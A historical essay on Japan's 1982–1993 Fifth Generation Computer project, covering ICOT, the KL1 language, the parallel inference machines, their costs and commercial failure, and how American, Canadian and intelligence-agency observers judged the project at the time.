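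*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relayed to American readers an account of the project's purpose by Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of the research centre. Furukawa writes that by about 1980 Japanese computer technology had caught up with the best abroad, so MITI and its advisers were discussing whether national projects should turn to riskier research that would contribute to science worldwide. He had a reason to emphasise science, since the project had no commercial results to point to in 1993. But the organisers had acted in line with that aim from the beginning. They asked foreign institutes to take part, reported interim results at international symposiums and brought in foreign researchers to help design the central programming language. MITI may still have hoped that Japanese firms would be the first to profit.

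### ICOT and its lenders

MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982. Like the joint laboratory of the VLSI project, it brought engineers on loan from competing firms to work in one place. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that firms normally wanted their people back in less than four or five years. By the end, many researchers had stayed that long, so ICOT had to return them and ask the firms for younger ones.

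The institute started with about 40 researchers and had about 100 at its largest. Michard (1992) puts the later number at about 200, including foreign visitors, but Uchida, who helped to manage the research, counts 90 members in fiscal year 1991. He also counts 500 researchers, engineers and managers at the firms and software houses under contract to ICOT, and Michard may have included some of them. By Uchida's figures, about 15 percent of the project's staff were at ICOT, not much more than the joint laboratory's share of the VLSI project.

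The firms were less willing to contribute money than they had been in the VLSI project, where the five makers had paid about 57 percent of the cost. They had invested in ICOT's foundation, but according to Furukawa, MITI covered the Fifth Generation project's whole budget every year. MITI could justify this because the new project was further from any product. But the firms' participation is poor evidence that they believed in the plan, since they gave up little beyond the temporary use of some engineers and received contracts in return.

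Gallaire had worked on logic programming at ECRC, a research centre that three European computer makers ran together, and ICOT invited him to judge its results in 1992. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he called it disappointing that the Japanese manufacturers were not using the technology, even though they had supplied staff and worked as subcontractors. He wondered whether ICOT had tried hard enough to win their real support, but added that this might have been difficult after TRON and SIGMA, two other Japanese computing projects of the 1980s.

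### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT's first machine, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), was a single-processor workstation designed to run a version of Prolog. ICOT also wrote its operating system in an extended Prolog. The researchers developed their later systems on these workstations.

They soon ran into what Furukawa calls a serious problem with Prolog, its lack of concurrency. A concurrent language can describe activities that run at the same time and exchange information, as an operating system or a parallel machine requires. In April 1983 Furukawa began to lead a group to design a new "kernel language", the layer between the hardware and all the other software. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of that language, described the process in *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), a 2018 talk to Japanese software scientists. The group wanted a general-purpose language that could express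 parallel algorithms, be used to write an operating system and handle programs as data. In October 1983 it invited Keith Clark and Steve Gregory from Britain and Ehud Shapiro from Israel, who had designed their own concurrent logic languages. Shapiro looked at the draft requirements and said they had "too many good features".

The group then looked for the smallest set of features that would make logic programming concurrent. In December 1984, Ueda proposed a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). He wrote a first working version in a day and a half. The hardware designers also liked GHC, and early in 1985 ICOT adopted it as the basis of KL1, the parallel language in which it wrote the rest of its software. Ueda thinks the various groups could agree on GHC because it was so simple.

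A KL1 program consists of many small processes. Each process waits until it has the information one of its rules needs, then chooses a rule that applies and follows it. Processes communicate through the unknowns, with one process filling in a value and others reading it. Each unknown can be filled in only once, so no process can read a value that later changes. This removes a common source of errors in parallel programs, in which the result depends on which processor acts first.

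ICOT wrote its parallel operating system, PIMOS, entirely in KL1. Programmers wrote the 44,000 lines of the first version in half a year, and the system grew to about 200,000 lines by 1992.

### The machines

The table below lists the main machines, with speeds and numbers from Ueda's talk. The PSI speeds are for the Prolog-like language, and the Multi-PSI speed is for KL1.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Speed in LIPS | Copies |
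|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1983 | 1 | 35,000 | 100 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | 330,000 | 300 |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | 5 million | 6 |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million | not given |

The second PSI, called PSI-II, was more than nine times as fast as the first. Part of the gain came from an efficient method of compiling Prolog that the British computer scientist David Warren had devised. Multi-PSI joined 64 PSI-II processors in a grid. Each processor did about 78,000 inferences per second, less than a quarter of the speed of a PSI-II running on its own. The two figures are for different languages, but they suggest that running a parallel language on many processors made each one considerably slower.

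The final machines were the Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs). ICOT and the manufacturers built five models, described in AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, to compare different designs. PIM/p had up to 512 processors in clusters of eight. The processors in a cluster shared memory, and the clusters exchanged messages over a network. PIM/c had a similar arrangement with up to 256 processors, while PIM/m linked 256 processors in a plain grid. PIM/k and PIM/i were experimental machines with 16 processors each. ICOT's overview gives a figure of "about 1,000 processors in total", which is correct but combines five separate machines, whereas the plan was for one prototype of that size.

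It is harder to tell whether the machines met the speed target. Ueda's figure of 200 million LIPS for PIM/m comes to about 780,000 per processor. Furukawa's figures imply only 200,000, because he predicts that one circuit board will reach 20 million LIPS by about 2000 and says this is 100 times as fast as PIM, which had one processor on each board. At that rate, PIM/m would reach about 51 million LIPS and a full PIM/p about 102 million. Ueda may be quoting a peak speed and Furukawa a more typical one. Both sets of figures are far below a billion LIPS, but the project easily passed 100 million by Ueda's figure, while by Furukawa's only the largest model did, and only just.

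The best demonstration of the machines was MGTP, a program that proves mathematical theorems. Theorem provers explore an enormous number of possible steps, and nobody can predict which branches will grow, so the work is hard to divide evenly among processors. In late 1991 MGTP's speed on a PIM increased almost in proportion to the number of processors. It went on to solve open problems in algebra. Stickel (1992), a theorem-proving specialist from the American institute SRI, writes in *Report on ICOT* that a 256-processor PIM solved one of them in three hours, when a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. The month is presumably an estimate, but even half that speed-up would have been a very good result for such an irregular problem.

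The applications in the original plan fared much worse.

| Target in the 1981 plan | Result |
|---|---|
| One prototype with 1,000 processors | Largest machine had up to 512; the five models had 1,056 together |
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 51 to 200 million for PIM/m, depending on the source |
| Prototype in ten years | Ten years, with an eleventh for evaluation and improvements |
| Machine translation: 100,000 words, 90 percent accuracy | Research on language understanding, but no such system in ICOT's overview |
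| Consultation systems with 10,000 rules | Experimental expert systems, among them Helic-II for legal reasoning, but none of this size in ICOT's overview |

ICOT had lowered its aims in translation well before the project ended. Its director, Fuchi, wrote in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that the project proposed basic technologies for future systems, including translation systems. Such technologies are much easier to deliver than a translator with a stated accuracy.

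Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, defends the project by arguing that the public mistook a vision of knowledge engineering for its final targets. This is partly right, because the formal goal was a prototype computer and the software to run it. But the committee had published numbers for vocabulary, accuracy and rules, which readers could reasonably take as targets. The grander vision also helped the organisers, since a translating computer is easier to explain to a finance ministry than a concurrent logic language.

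### What it cost

Furukawa gives the budget by stage.

| Fiscal years | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| 1982–1984 | about 8 |
| 1985–1988 | about 22 |
| 1989–1991 | about 21 |
| 1992 | 3.6 |

This adds up to 54.6 billion yen, which he gives as about 54 billion. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives 54.15 billion. A smaller follow-on project from 1993 to 1995 cost another 2.6 billion according to Uchida, or 2.8 billion according to Ueda. Totals of about 57 billion yen evidently include this project.

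Dollar figures vary much more. Ishikawa converts his total to $417 million, which assumes 130 yen to the dollar. At 243 yen, the rate used above for the VLSI project, the same sum is $223 million. Because the yen rose sharply during the 1980s, the project looked far more expensive in dollars at the end than it would have at the start. Western accounts often give $850 million, about twice Ishikawa's figure. This probably reflects an early expectation that the firms would match the government's money, which they did not.

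The state spent an average of about 5 billion yen a year on the Fifth Generation project, less than the 7.5 billion a year it had put into the VLSI project. Even the highest annual budget Uchida gives, for 1991, was 7.2 billion. With the firms' share included, the VLSI project's yearly budget was more than three times the Fifth Generation average. By computer industry standards, the Fifth Generation project was a medium-sized research programme that received an extraordinary amount of publicity.

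### Why the machines found no buyers

The project depended on special hardware, and ordinary processors improved faster than ICOT could build new machines. A processor designed for inference has an advantage. PSI-II ran at 6.67 MHz and reached 330,000 LIPS, so it needed only about 20 clock cycles for each inference. But ICOT had built only about 400 PSIs in all, while makers of ordinary workstations could spread the cost of a new chip over many more customers.

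The clearest evidence against ICOT's hardware came from its own software. In November 1993 ICOT released KLIC, which translates KL1 into C so that it can run on ordinary workstations. Uchida reports speeds of 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from DEC, both American companies. The DEC machine was nearly five times as fast as one PIM/m processor on Ueda's figure, and more than eighteen times as fast on Furukawa's. It had about three-quarters of the speed of the 64-processor Multi-PSI of five years before. The comparison somewhat favors the workstations, because this version of KLIC ran on one processor and did not have to coordinate others. A complete PIM was still much faster. But customers no longer needed special processors to run logic programs, and those who wanted a parallel machine could soon buy one made from ordinary chips.

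American companies that sold special workstations for Lisp, the main language of AI research at the time, also made this mistake and lost their market to general-purpose machines in the late 1980s.

The change of language also weakened the case for the machines. KL1 is a "committed choice" language, which means that once a process has chosen a rule, it cannot go back and try another. In the family example, a program written this way might choose Mika as Hana's child, find that Mika has no children and report that Hana has no grandchildren. The programmer has to write the search explicitly to get the right answer. The designers had good reasons for this restriction. When many processes are exchanging information, undoing one choice means undoing everything that other processes have done as a result, and an operating system cannot undo some actions, such as printing a page.

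The original argument had been that the same logical statements would express knowledge and keep a parallel machine busy. With KL1, ICOT kept the parallelism but gave up much of the ability to express knowledge directly. Researchers elsewhere were trying to run ordinary logic programs in parallel without changing the language, and *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (Ueda, 1989) compares the two approaches in detail. In a later paper, *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, Ueda admits that many people think languages like his have little to do with the rest of logic programming. They are partly right, but such languages could still be used for search. Ueda had proposed ways to do this by 1986, and MGTP did an enormous amount of searching in KL1. But experts wrote MGTP, and the plan had been to spare ordinary users that kind of work.

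Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist, thinks the choice of logic was wrong from the start. *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems* (Hewitt, 2009) describes ICOT as trying to commit fully to logic programming. It argues that logic cannot express all concurrent computing, because the order in which messages arrive can affect the result and nobody can deduce that order from the program. Hewitt is hardly a neutral critic, since he invented the actor model, a rival theory of concurrent computing. His theoretical argument is serious, but it explains little about sales, since customers bought millions of computers that they programmed in C, a language with no foundation in logic.

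Changing the language also delayed the work. The early software was written for Prolog-like languages on single processors, and ICOT could not write large parallel programs until Multi-PSI and PIMOS were working in 1988. MGTP succeeded on a PIM in late 1991, about half a year before the project's final conference. ICOT had more than fifty research themes in the last stage, including about twenty parallel applications, but little time to make any of them useful to outsiders.

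Several of the applications were not ready for customers. Quixote was a language for describing complicated knowledge such as legal rules. Uchida calls its speed and stability unsatisfactory because it had so many functions. Kappa was a database system for irregular data such as dictionaries and genetic sequences. After the researchers rebuilt it, partly in C, it handled complex data almost as fast as an ordinary database on a single processor. That was respectable for a research system, but it gave companies no reason to switch. Helic-II predicted the possible judgments in a criminal case from past cases and the penal code, but Uchida writes that its ultimate goal was still very far away. In 1992 Gallaire saw few real-world applications, although he thought the legal reasoning and theorem proving were promising.

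All the major software ran only on PIMs, which no company sold. Without software that customers wanted, manufacturers had no reason to sell PIMs, so outside programmers could not buy one and had no reason to write for it. MITI might have ended this deadlock by ordering machines for public offices and universities, as NTT did with the computers it developed. Instead it appointed a committee to assess the project. The committee rated the results highly academically, but found them so far from market needs that computer companies could not commercialise them within a few years.

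### The case for the project

Most of the favourable judgements come from people close to the project. In March 1993 the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, published personal accounts by Fuchi, Furukawa, Ueda and four others, most of whom had worked at ICOT or with it. The foreign evaluations of 1992 came from a workshop ICOT held during its final conference. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the meeting was closed, and the organisers expected to hear from foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, and wanted to thank them. Bibel, Gallaire and Stickel were all listed as participants. Their praise is therefore somewhat less reliable, but their criticisms are probably sincere. Bibel wrote that the economic impact was "probably close to zero", although he expected it to grow and perhaps become enormous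 in the long run.

The project's best-supported benefit was the training of researchers. About thirty people who had worked on it at ICOT or in the firms moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and many earned doctorates for their work on the project. Gallaire firmly believed that Japanese firms would draw on ICOT's engineers when they started to build parallel systems, because these engineers had already designed several machines, networks and an operating system. This is plausible, but neither he nor Uchida could show how many engineers used these skills after returning to their companies. The firms would have trained some of them in parallel computing anyway, since Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were all developing parallel supercomputers by then.

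The project also influenced research into programming languages. Ueda traces several later lines of work to concurrent logic programming (CLP). One is a general theory in which processes communicate by adding constraints to a shared store and checking what follows from them. Another is Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing programs that solve systems of constraints. He also includes X10, IBM's language for high-performance computers. Ian Foster, an American specialist in large-scale computing, wrote to him that the parallel scripting language Swift "is really CLP in another guise". Ueda has an obvious interest in crediting CLP, and the later work may also have drawn on other sources. Foster's remark is better evidence because he was describing his own work.

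ICOT released its software for free from August 1992. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files, and dozens of universities in Japan and abroad were using KLIC to teach parallel programming. These numbers are modest for a project of this size, but publishing the software was a clear change from the VLSI project, whose association had kept its director from speaking in Washington about his laboratory. Publication was easier for the firms to accept because they had not paid for the software and saw no way to sell it.

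*Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency: The hard-won lessons of the Fifth Generation Computer project* (Ueda, 2018) describes the project's technical goal as knowledge processing on top of parallel hardware. In a talk the same year, Ueda questioned whether anyone can give such a large project a single mark, since there is no common scale for adding up its academic, economic, social and human results, and it is almost impossible to compare it with alternatives that nobody tried. Both points are fair. Ueda also thinks that even 25 years is too short a time to judge the academic value of the project's concepts. That may be true, but MITI had also paid for a new kind of computer, which by 1993 had clearly failed to find users.

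The programme chairman who invited Ueda to give the talk was born in 1981. He had grown up believing that the project was a great failure, and had changed his mind after hearing Ueda speak. By then many-processor computers had become ordinary. In 2016 Ueda had revived KLIC for them, and found that one processor core now ran its programs about ten times as fast as ten cores had twenty years earlier. The planners of 1981 had been right that computers would have many processors, but these were general-purpose processors, and most programmers used them without logic programming.

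## How foreign observers judged the projects at the time

By 1983 Japanese firms had led the market for 64K memory chips for two years, much as the American critics of the VLSI project had feared. MITI, working largely with the same companies, was now promising computers that could reason and a scientific machine about twenty times as fast as existing ones. Many American and European observers expected it to succeed again. Others, including some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence, had doubts from the start. The doubters were mostly right about the Fifth Generation project, and their evidence was easy to obtain at the time.

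### The warning in *The Fifth Generation*

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck gave the best-known warning in a 1983 book. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing a disease. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an excerpt from the book in the magazine Creative Computing, argues that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of a nation's wealth. In their view, machines that could reason would make professionals many times more productive. Japanese companies would sell these machines and use them to design better goods of every other kind, so the first country to have them could win in almost any market.

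Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the technology would turn its holder's small lead into a decisive one in any competition, and that Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world" by the middle of the 1990s. They also thought that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the information business, so most disappointing news about the project would not have counted against their forecast. ICOT did partially succeed, by building working parallel machines, but Japan gained no such lead.

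Some of their evidence came from Japanese planning documents, in which the planners wrote that the project would give Japan "bargaining power" and raise productivity in fields such as farming, fishing and services. The remark about bargaining power is evidence of what the planners wanted, but it is far from a plan to dominate other countries. In the same documents, they also promised better understanding between cultures and new insight into the mechanisms of life. They may have promised so much because they needed money from the finance ministry.

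The two authors had also visited ICOT in August 1982, less than four months after it opened. They found forty researchers sitting at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger computer elsewhere. They admitted that most American graduate students would have scorned it. A minority of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had sent people only under pressure from MITI. When the hardware group proposed to build a prototype in two years, Fuchi lost his temper, asked for it in a year and a half and told them to relax quality assurance.

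Feigenbaum and McCorduck read these scenes as signs of a bold leader with a young and devoted staff. They were partly right, since ICOT had its first machine running in 1983. But the same scenes show a small laboratory with little equipment, which some of its own backers did not believe in. Feigenbaum and McCorduck deserve credit for giving readers this evidence.

*The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, urged the United States to start a programme of its own at once. Reviewers disagreed about what kind of programme the two had in mind. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), writing for the New York Times, reported that they would most like a "national center for knowledge technology", which would collect all knowledge and distribute it far more cheaply and quickly. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in The New York Review of Books that they were recommending an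 effort on the scale of the moon landings. John McCarthy, Feigenbaum's colleague at Stanford, thought they were properly cautious about the kind of project America needed. These accounts are compatible if Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a large, well-funded effort but had not decided what form it should take.

Computers did eventually learn to translate, hold conversations and answer expert questions, so the book was right to take such machines seriously. But this happened decades later than the book predicted, through methods that owed little to logic programming, and MITI's project gave Japan no head start.

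### Reviewers, journalists and specialists

Lehmann-Haupt was impressed by the book, though he did not fully endorse what he called its apocalypse. He repeated its claim that even if the Japanese fell short of their grand design, they would probably achieve enough to make competition pointless, leaving the United States as the first great "post-industrial agrarian society". He added that some people thought the Pentagon's research agency and several industry groups had already recognized the challenge.

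Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) opens with three dozen scientists in a Tokyo skyscraper and a $450 million commitment from the Japanese government. MITI had made no such commitment, because it had to negotiate the budget every year. Feigenbaum and McCorduck described the sum more accurately as money the government planned to spend over a decade. They expected the companies to match it and perhaps contribute twice as much, but the companies did not. At 243 yen to the dollar, $450 million was about 109 billion yen, twice what MITI eventually spent.

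The trade journal article *Intelligent supercomputers* compared the project to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch had startled Americans, and described American firms as stepping up their research in response. A US government catalogue entry for *The fifth generation*, from about the same time, summarises the American response as weak and almost nonexistent. The two descriptions probably differ because the writers wanted to count different things, since company research is much less visible than a national plan.

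The phrase "intelligent supercomputers" also combined two separate projects. MITI had assigned fast arithmetic to the Superspeed project and reasoning to the Fifth Generation project. A reader who thought of them as one machine would have assumed that Japan's considerable skill in building fast arithmetic hardware would also lead to success in artificial intelligence.

Some specialists welcomed the plan. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (1982) praised the Japanese for recognising what logic programming could contribute to artificial intelligence, databases and parallel computing. He had helped found logic programming, so MITI had in effect endorsed his life's work. He knew the language well but was much less independent in judging its prospects. By about a year after its announcement, the project had become a topic of debate. Warren (1982), whose compiling method ICOT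 later used, covered both the project and the reactions to it in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*.

### The visitors from the weapons laboratories

In February 1982 computer scientists from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, visited several Japanese computer makers. They described the trip in *Japanese supercomputer technology*, published in the journal Science that December. They were evidently thinking as customers as well as rivals, since they went both to assess Japanese supercomputers and to tell the makers what the US Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, needed from a more powerful machine.

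*Japanese supercomputer technology* said that both MITI projects would probably succeed. It warned that if they did, advanced economic and military research in the United States might come to depend on foreign supercomputers.

The forecast was fairly accurate for the Superspeed project, which met its speed target, and Japanese companies did build machines as fast as Cray's. The visitors were experts in such computers and had talked to the people who made them. They had much less information about the Fifth Generation project because ICOT opened two months after their trip, so they could not have seen any of its work.

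American research did come to depend on Japan, as some observers had feared, but for parts rather than whole supercomputers. American laboratories bought hardly any Japanese supercomputers, partly because political pressure kept the machines out of the United States, but Cray and ETA bought chips from Fujitsu and Hitachi. Los Alamos had little to lose by raising the alarm in *Science*. It wanted faster computers, and the warning might persuade Congress to pay for them.

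A panel of American scientists under the mathematician Peter Lax was more restrained. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* described the United States as still the world leader in developing, selling and using supercomputers. It warned of a "distinct danger" that the country would fail to secure this position, because its government had slackened its support in the 1970s while other governments had increased theirs. The first Japanese supercomputers then came on the market in 1983 and, according to The Scientist's *A Supercomputer Exchange*, shocked American industry and government.

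It is hard to say whether the panel was right, because the US government did spend more on supercomputing afterwards, which may have prevented the outcome the panel warned of. The same argument is weaker for the Fifth Generation, though defenders of the book might make it. ICOT's machines failed to find buyers in Japan, where no American programme was keeping them out, and the ordinary processors that overtook them, some of them American, would have improved anyway.

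### The sceptics

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote an assessment that has held up better than most. It appeared in the political magazine *Reason* as *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). In *fifth generation*, Haddad (1984) gave the publication date as April 1984 and shared the text with an online discussion group, so other specialists could read it at once.

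McCarthy thought that building the Fifth Generation project's parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful that the project could move the centre of computing from arithmetic to the intelligent use of knowledge in ten years. The planners had not defined the level of intelligence they wanted, or the applications. Some of their goals, such as giving computers common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

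Common sense here means the ordinary knowledge people use without noticing it, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a person cannot be in two places at once. An expert system that lacks it can give absurd answers as soon as a question strays outside its rules. This was McCarthy's own field, so when he visited ICOT he asked who was working on it and was told that no one was. He also doubted that people on loan from computer companies for three years could make much progress on such a problem. These short loans were supposed to be one of the project's strengths. They had worked well for testing electron-beam machines, where the companies already had the ideas, but an open scientific question may occupy a researcher for a whole career.

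He was right on both counts, although he made the engineering sound easier than it was. ICOT had to change its central language, and its large machines were ready only near the end of the project. He also had a stake in the matter, since he was complaining that nobody was doing his kind of research. But he had asked a simple factual question and reported the answer, which any other visitor could have checked.

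McCarthy also objected to the proposed remedy, an Apollo-style programme. He argued that such a programme works when planners can see most of the way to the goal at the start, as they could with the moon landing. They then promote everything in the plan and cut everything else, which would be disastrous if no one can tell which research will matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. As a warning, he pointed out that the integrated circuits of his day came from an approach the US government had refused to support in 1960. In *Reason*, he also complained of "apocalyptic language" implying that only one country's computer industry could survive.

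Weizenbaum, who had long criticised his own field on moral grounds, had a different objection to the book. Most of his review is about whether people should want to live among the machines that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described. He also predicted that Japanese hardware over the next ten years would be impressive but "nothing radically in advance of American designs", and he gave the project as a whole very little chance of full success. His main evidence was an earlier forecast. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of artificial intelligence, had announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and would match the range of the human mind in the "visible future". Twenty-five years later, machines were still far from matching that range.

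Weizenbaum argued from an earlier prediction that had failed. This was a sensible starting estimate, but it did not show that the new prediction would fail, and he said little about ICOT's particular plans. His forecast of the hardware was right. In The New York Review of Books, he told readers that Feigenbaum had helped found two companies selling artificial intelligence software. He also accused Feigenbaum and McCorduck of citing documents that did not exist and of leaving out references for views they disagreed with. In their exchange that December, they answered with a joking open letter, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they had not replied to these charges.

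Newspapers also covered the disagreement. In an April 1983 article, transcribed by the blogger rbielak in *Blast from the past*, Daily News science editor Edward Edelson contrasted Feigenbaum's views with those of Jacob Schwartz of New York University, who thought the Japanese goals unrealistic. Schwartz expected artificial intelligence to take "the next couple of centuries". That estimate now looks much too slow, but he was right that the project would not meet its goals.

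Edelson also gave figures that readers could use to test the plan. Only two or three expert systems were in use, and perhaps 50 to 100 people in the United States knew how to build one. Each rule took about an hour of interviewing, so the 10,000 rules in MITI's target would have taken one person about five years, or a small team one year. The number of rules was therefore not in itself absurd. The difficulty came afterwards, because experts forget to mention many of their assumptions and the system needs constant correction. Feigenbaum, speaking about the field he knew most directly, hoped that computers would one day interview the experts, but told Edelson that this would take many years.

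Despite their dispute, Feigenbaum and Schwartz both thought that American research was fragmented and that the dominant supercomputers would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised. Even a thorough sceptic about reasoning machines could therefore support the call to organise. This agreement mattered more than the dispute for most of the budgets and new programmes that followed from the debate.

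### Two weeks in Japan

Computer scientists from the University of Waterloo in Canada made a more thorough inspection in October and November 1984. They visited Mitsubishi Electric, Oki and Fujitsu and attended ICOT's international conference. *Fifth Generation Computing 1984* (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, 1984) is their report on the trip for the Canadian government.

The visitors reported that ICOT had met its goals for the first three years on schedule. They found none of the results "technologically breathtaking" and thought that much of the work was catching up and some was misguided or naive. The Mitsubishi laboratory, which was building the PSI workstations, impressed them with its speed and enthusiasm, although they thought the machine had at least one serious design mistake. Oki had built a similar workstation that did 10,000 inferences per second, but the visitors felt that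 its designers had followed ICOT's specification without thinking hard about what the machine was for. Oki was also simulating circuits in Prolog, which one of the visitors compared to cracking walnuts with a sledgehammer.

The foreign visitors could learn less about how committed the companies were. They noticed little enthusiasm for ICOT at Fujitsu, the largest Japanese computer maker. Oki and Mitsubishi Electric each told them that it had sent ICOT its best young engineers, while other companies had sent third-raters. Such interviews are poor evidence of commitment, because no company would admit to a foreign visitor that it had sent the engineers it could spare.

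The most useful technical evidence came from researchers at the conference who had measured how much faster logic programs ran when several operations could proceed at once. They could keep only four to six operations going at the same time, and the programs ran two to four times as fast. MITI planned to use a thousand processors. Aleliunas and colleagues called the result hardly encouraging, but noted that the data were preliminary and that careless programming might have been to blame. They were right to be cautious, because seven years later ICOT's theorem prover made good use of 256 processors, though with a different language and expert programmers.

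They also suggested that the big parallel machine might not matter much, because desktop computers and networks were making large mainframes less important in ordinary computing and the same could happen in "knowledge-based" computing. Something close to this did happen when workstations from American companies ran ICOT's software at a respectable speed. They made the remark only in passing in 1984, but few other foreign observers came as close to explaining why the machines failed.

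The team recommended that Canada start its own programme immediately, and warned that it would otherwise slip slowly into the position of an underdeveloped country. The Japanese had made few breathtaking steps in consumer electronics, machine tools, ships or cars either, the team argued, yet they had won those markets. It thought that in ten years the market for knowledge processing might be as large as the whole information technology market of 1984, with the Japanese "in the driver's seat". The analogy is weaker than it looks, because buyers already wanted cars and television sets when Japanese companies learned to make them well, whereas nobody knew, as the team acknowledged, whether a market for reasoning machines would exist.

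University researchers in the field wrote in one report that researchers in other countries were justifying their own proposals by comparison with the Japanese programme. They did the same in proposing a joint research programme of universities and industry. Government and industry would pay for it, and the council that was the chief sponsor of Canadian university research in science and engineering would run it.

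### What the American intelligence agencies asked

On 24 January 1983 the White House science office convened a committee on supercomputers. Two days later a member of the staff that coordinated the American intelligence agencies reported on the meeting to the directors of two of those agencies and to the executive director of the CIA. According to his memorandum, held in a CIA file, opinions differed so "dramatically" that the committee could not reach a consensus. The science office therefore sent the committee members seven questions and gave them less than two weeks to answer.

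Most of the questions were about the agencies' own needs. Agencies were asked whether they used a supercomputer and had firm plans to buy one of the next generation, whether they needed a fast calculating machine or a larger and more complex one based on artificial intelligence, and whether they had found an American supplier. They were also asked whether the federal government should pay for a "fifth generation supercomputer" or just tell industry what it wanted to buy. Only two questions concerned Japan directly: what effect successful Japanese machines would have on the agency, and how likely the agency thought the Japanese were to succeed and why.

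The author added that his own impression was of no strong commitment to government involvement in the next supercomputer or to a concentrated reaction to the Japanese project. This is evidence against the idea that Washington as a whole panicked, but it is one official's view from one week, and other parts of the government were already more interested.

He attached twenty charts on the Japanese plans. Some carry the name of Los Alamos, whose scientists had visited Japan the year before. The Fifth Generation charts gave officials roughly the information available in computer magazines. Their legible credits are to articles in the computer magazines Byte and Computerworld and to two papers written in May 1981, five months before MITI's committee presented its plan to foreigners. One of the papers was a memorandum on recently published information.

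The charts repeat MITI's targets, sometimes in a form that makes them seem even larger. One equates a single logical inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions, so the planned 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second would need between 10 billion and 1 trillion instructions per second. The personal workstation on the same chart was to perform 2 million instructions per second. Another chart lists translation at no more than 30 percent of the cost of a human translator. The charts also include a processor for 1 to 100 billion arithmetic operations per second among the Fifth Generation specifications, although MITI had moved that work to the Superspeed project. None of the legible charts includes an estimate of how likely the Japanese were to reach any of these targets.

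The CIA answered that it neither owned nor operated a supercomputer and had no firm plans to buy one. Its users were mostly interested in fast calculation, though it was looking into artificial intelligence. It generally could not use foreign computers for security reasons, so an American source was critical to any future use. The agency concluded that the government had to encourage such a source unless the government was content to leave the matter to the market.

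This is a better argument for American support than most in the public debate. It holds even if Japan does not dominate computing or want to. If American makers lost too much of their market and gave up, the agency would have no machine it could use, however friendly the Japanese were. But the argument applies to supercomputers like Cray's and gives little reason to copy ICOT.

The CIA's Office of Global Issues answered the question about Japan's prospects and was preparing a longer assessment of Japanese supercomputers, their marketing and their effect on American interests. The answer is still secret because the agency withheld the 26 pages after the office's covering note when it released the file in 2010. A further memorandum in the CIA files, from March 1983, is a request for the director's permission to present the findings so far and some preliminary recommendations. It shows that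 the work continued, but it does not show the outcome.

The same CIA office had better sources for its January 1984 study of NTT, which drew on embassy reports and interviews with NTT officials. The analysts treated the Fifth Generation project as one of many efforts in which NTT's laboratories took part. They also saw Japanese planning as less orderly than many journalists did. A major proposal at NTT, they wrote, often had to pass through at least eleven layers of management and a good deal of office politics. The study covers telephones and electronics in general, so it cannot replace the missing assessment of supercomputers.

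### How far behind Japan was

In a report chapter titled *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, compared the six leading producers of computers. Excluding parts, American production was worth $33.6 billion in 1982 and Japanese production $7.2 billion. Japanese output had grown faster, by 21 percent in a year compared with 12.3 percent for American output.

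If both countries had kept growing at these rates, Japan would have needed about 21 years to catch up:

33.55 ÷ 7.18 ≈ 4.67, and (1.21 ÷ 1.123)^21 ≈ 4.8.

That would have been in 2003. One year's growth is a poor guide to the next twenty, but anyone who expected Japan to dominate computing by the mid-1990s had to assume that its industry would grow far faster or that the American one would collapse.

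The trade figures gave more cause for worry. American imports of Japanese computers rose by 88 percent in 1982, to $729 million, while exports to Japan rose by 8 percent, to $777 million. The United States was about to buy more computers from Japan than it sold there. Overall, though, its computer exports were worth about four times as much as its imports.

The analysts warned against using research programmes to explain such figures. They wrote in a footnote that success in a market also takes production, distribution and selling, and is difficult to attribute to research or any other single factor. People needed this caution when they credited the VLSI project with Japan's lead in memory chips and expected the Fifth Generation project to produce a similar lead in computers.

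### Mistakes that the evidence of the time could have prevented

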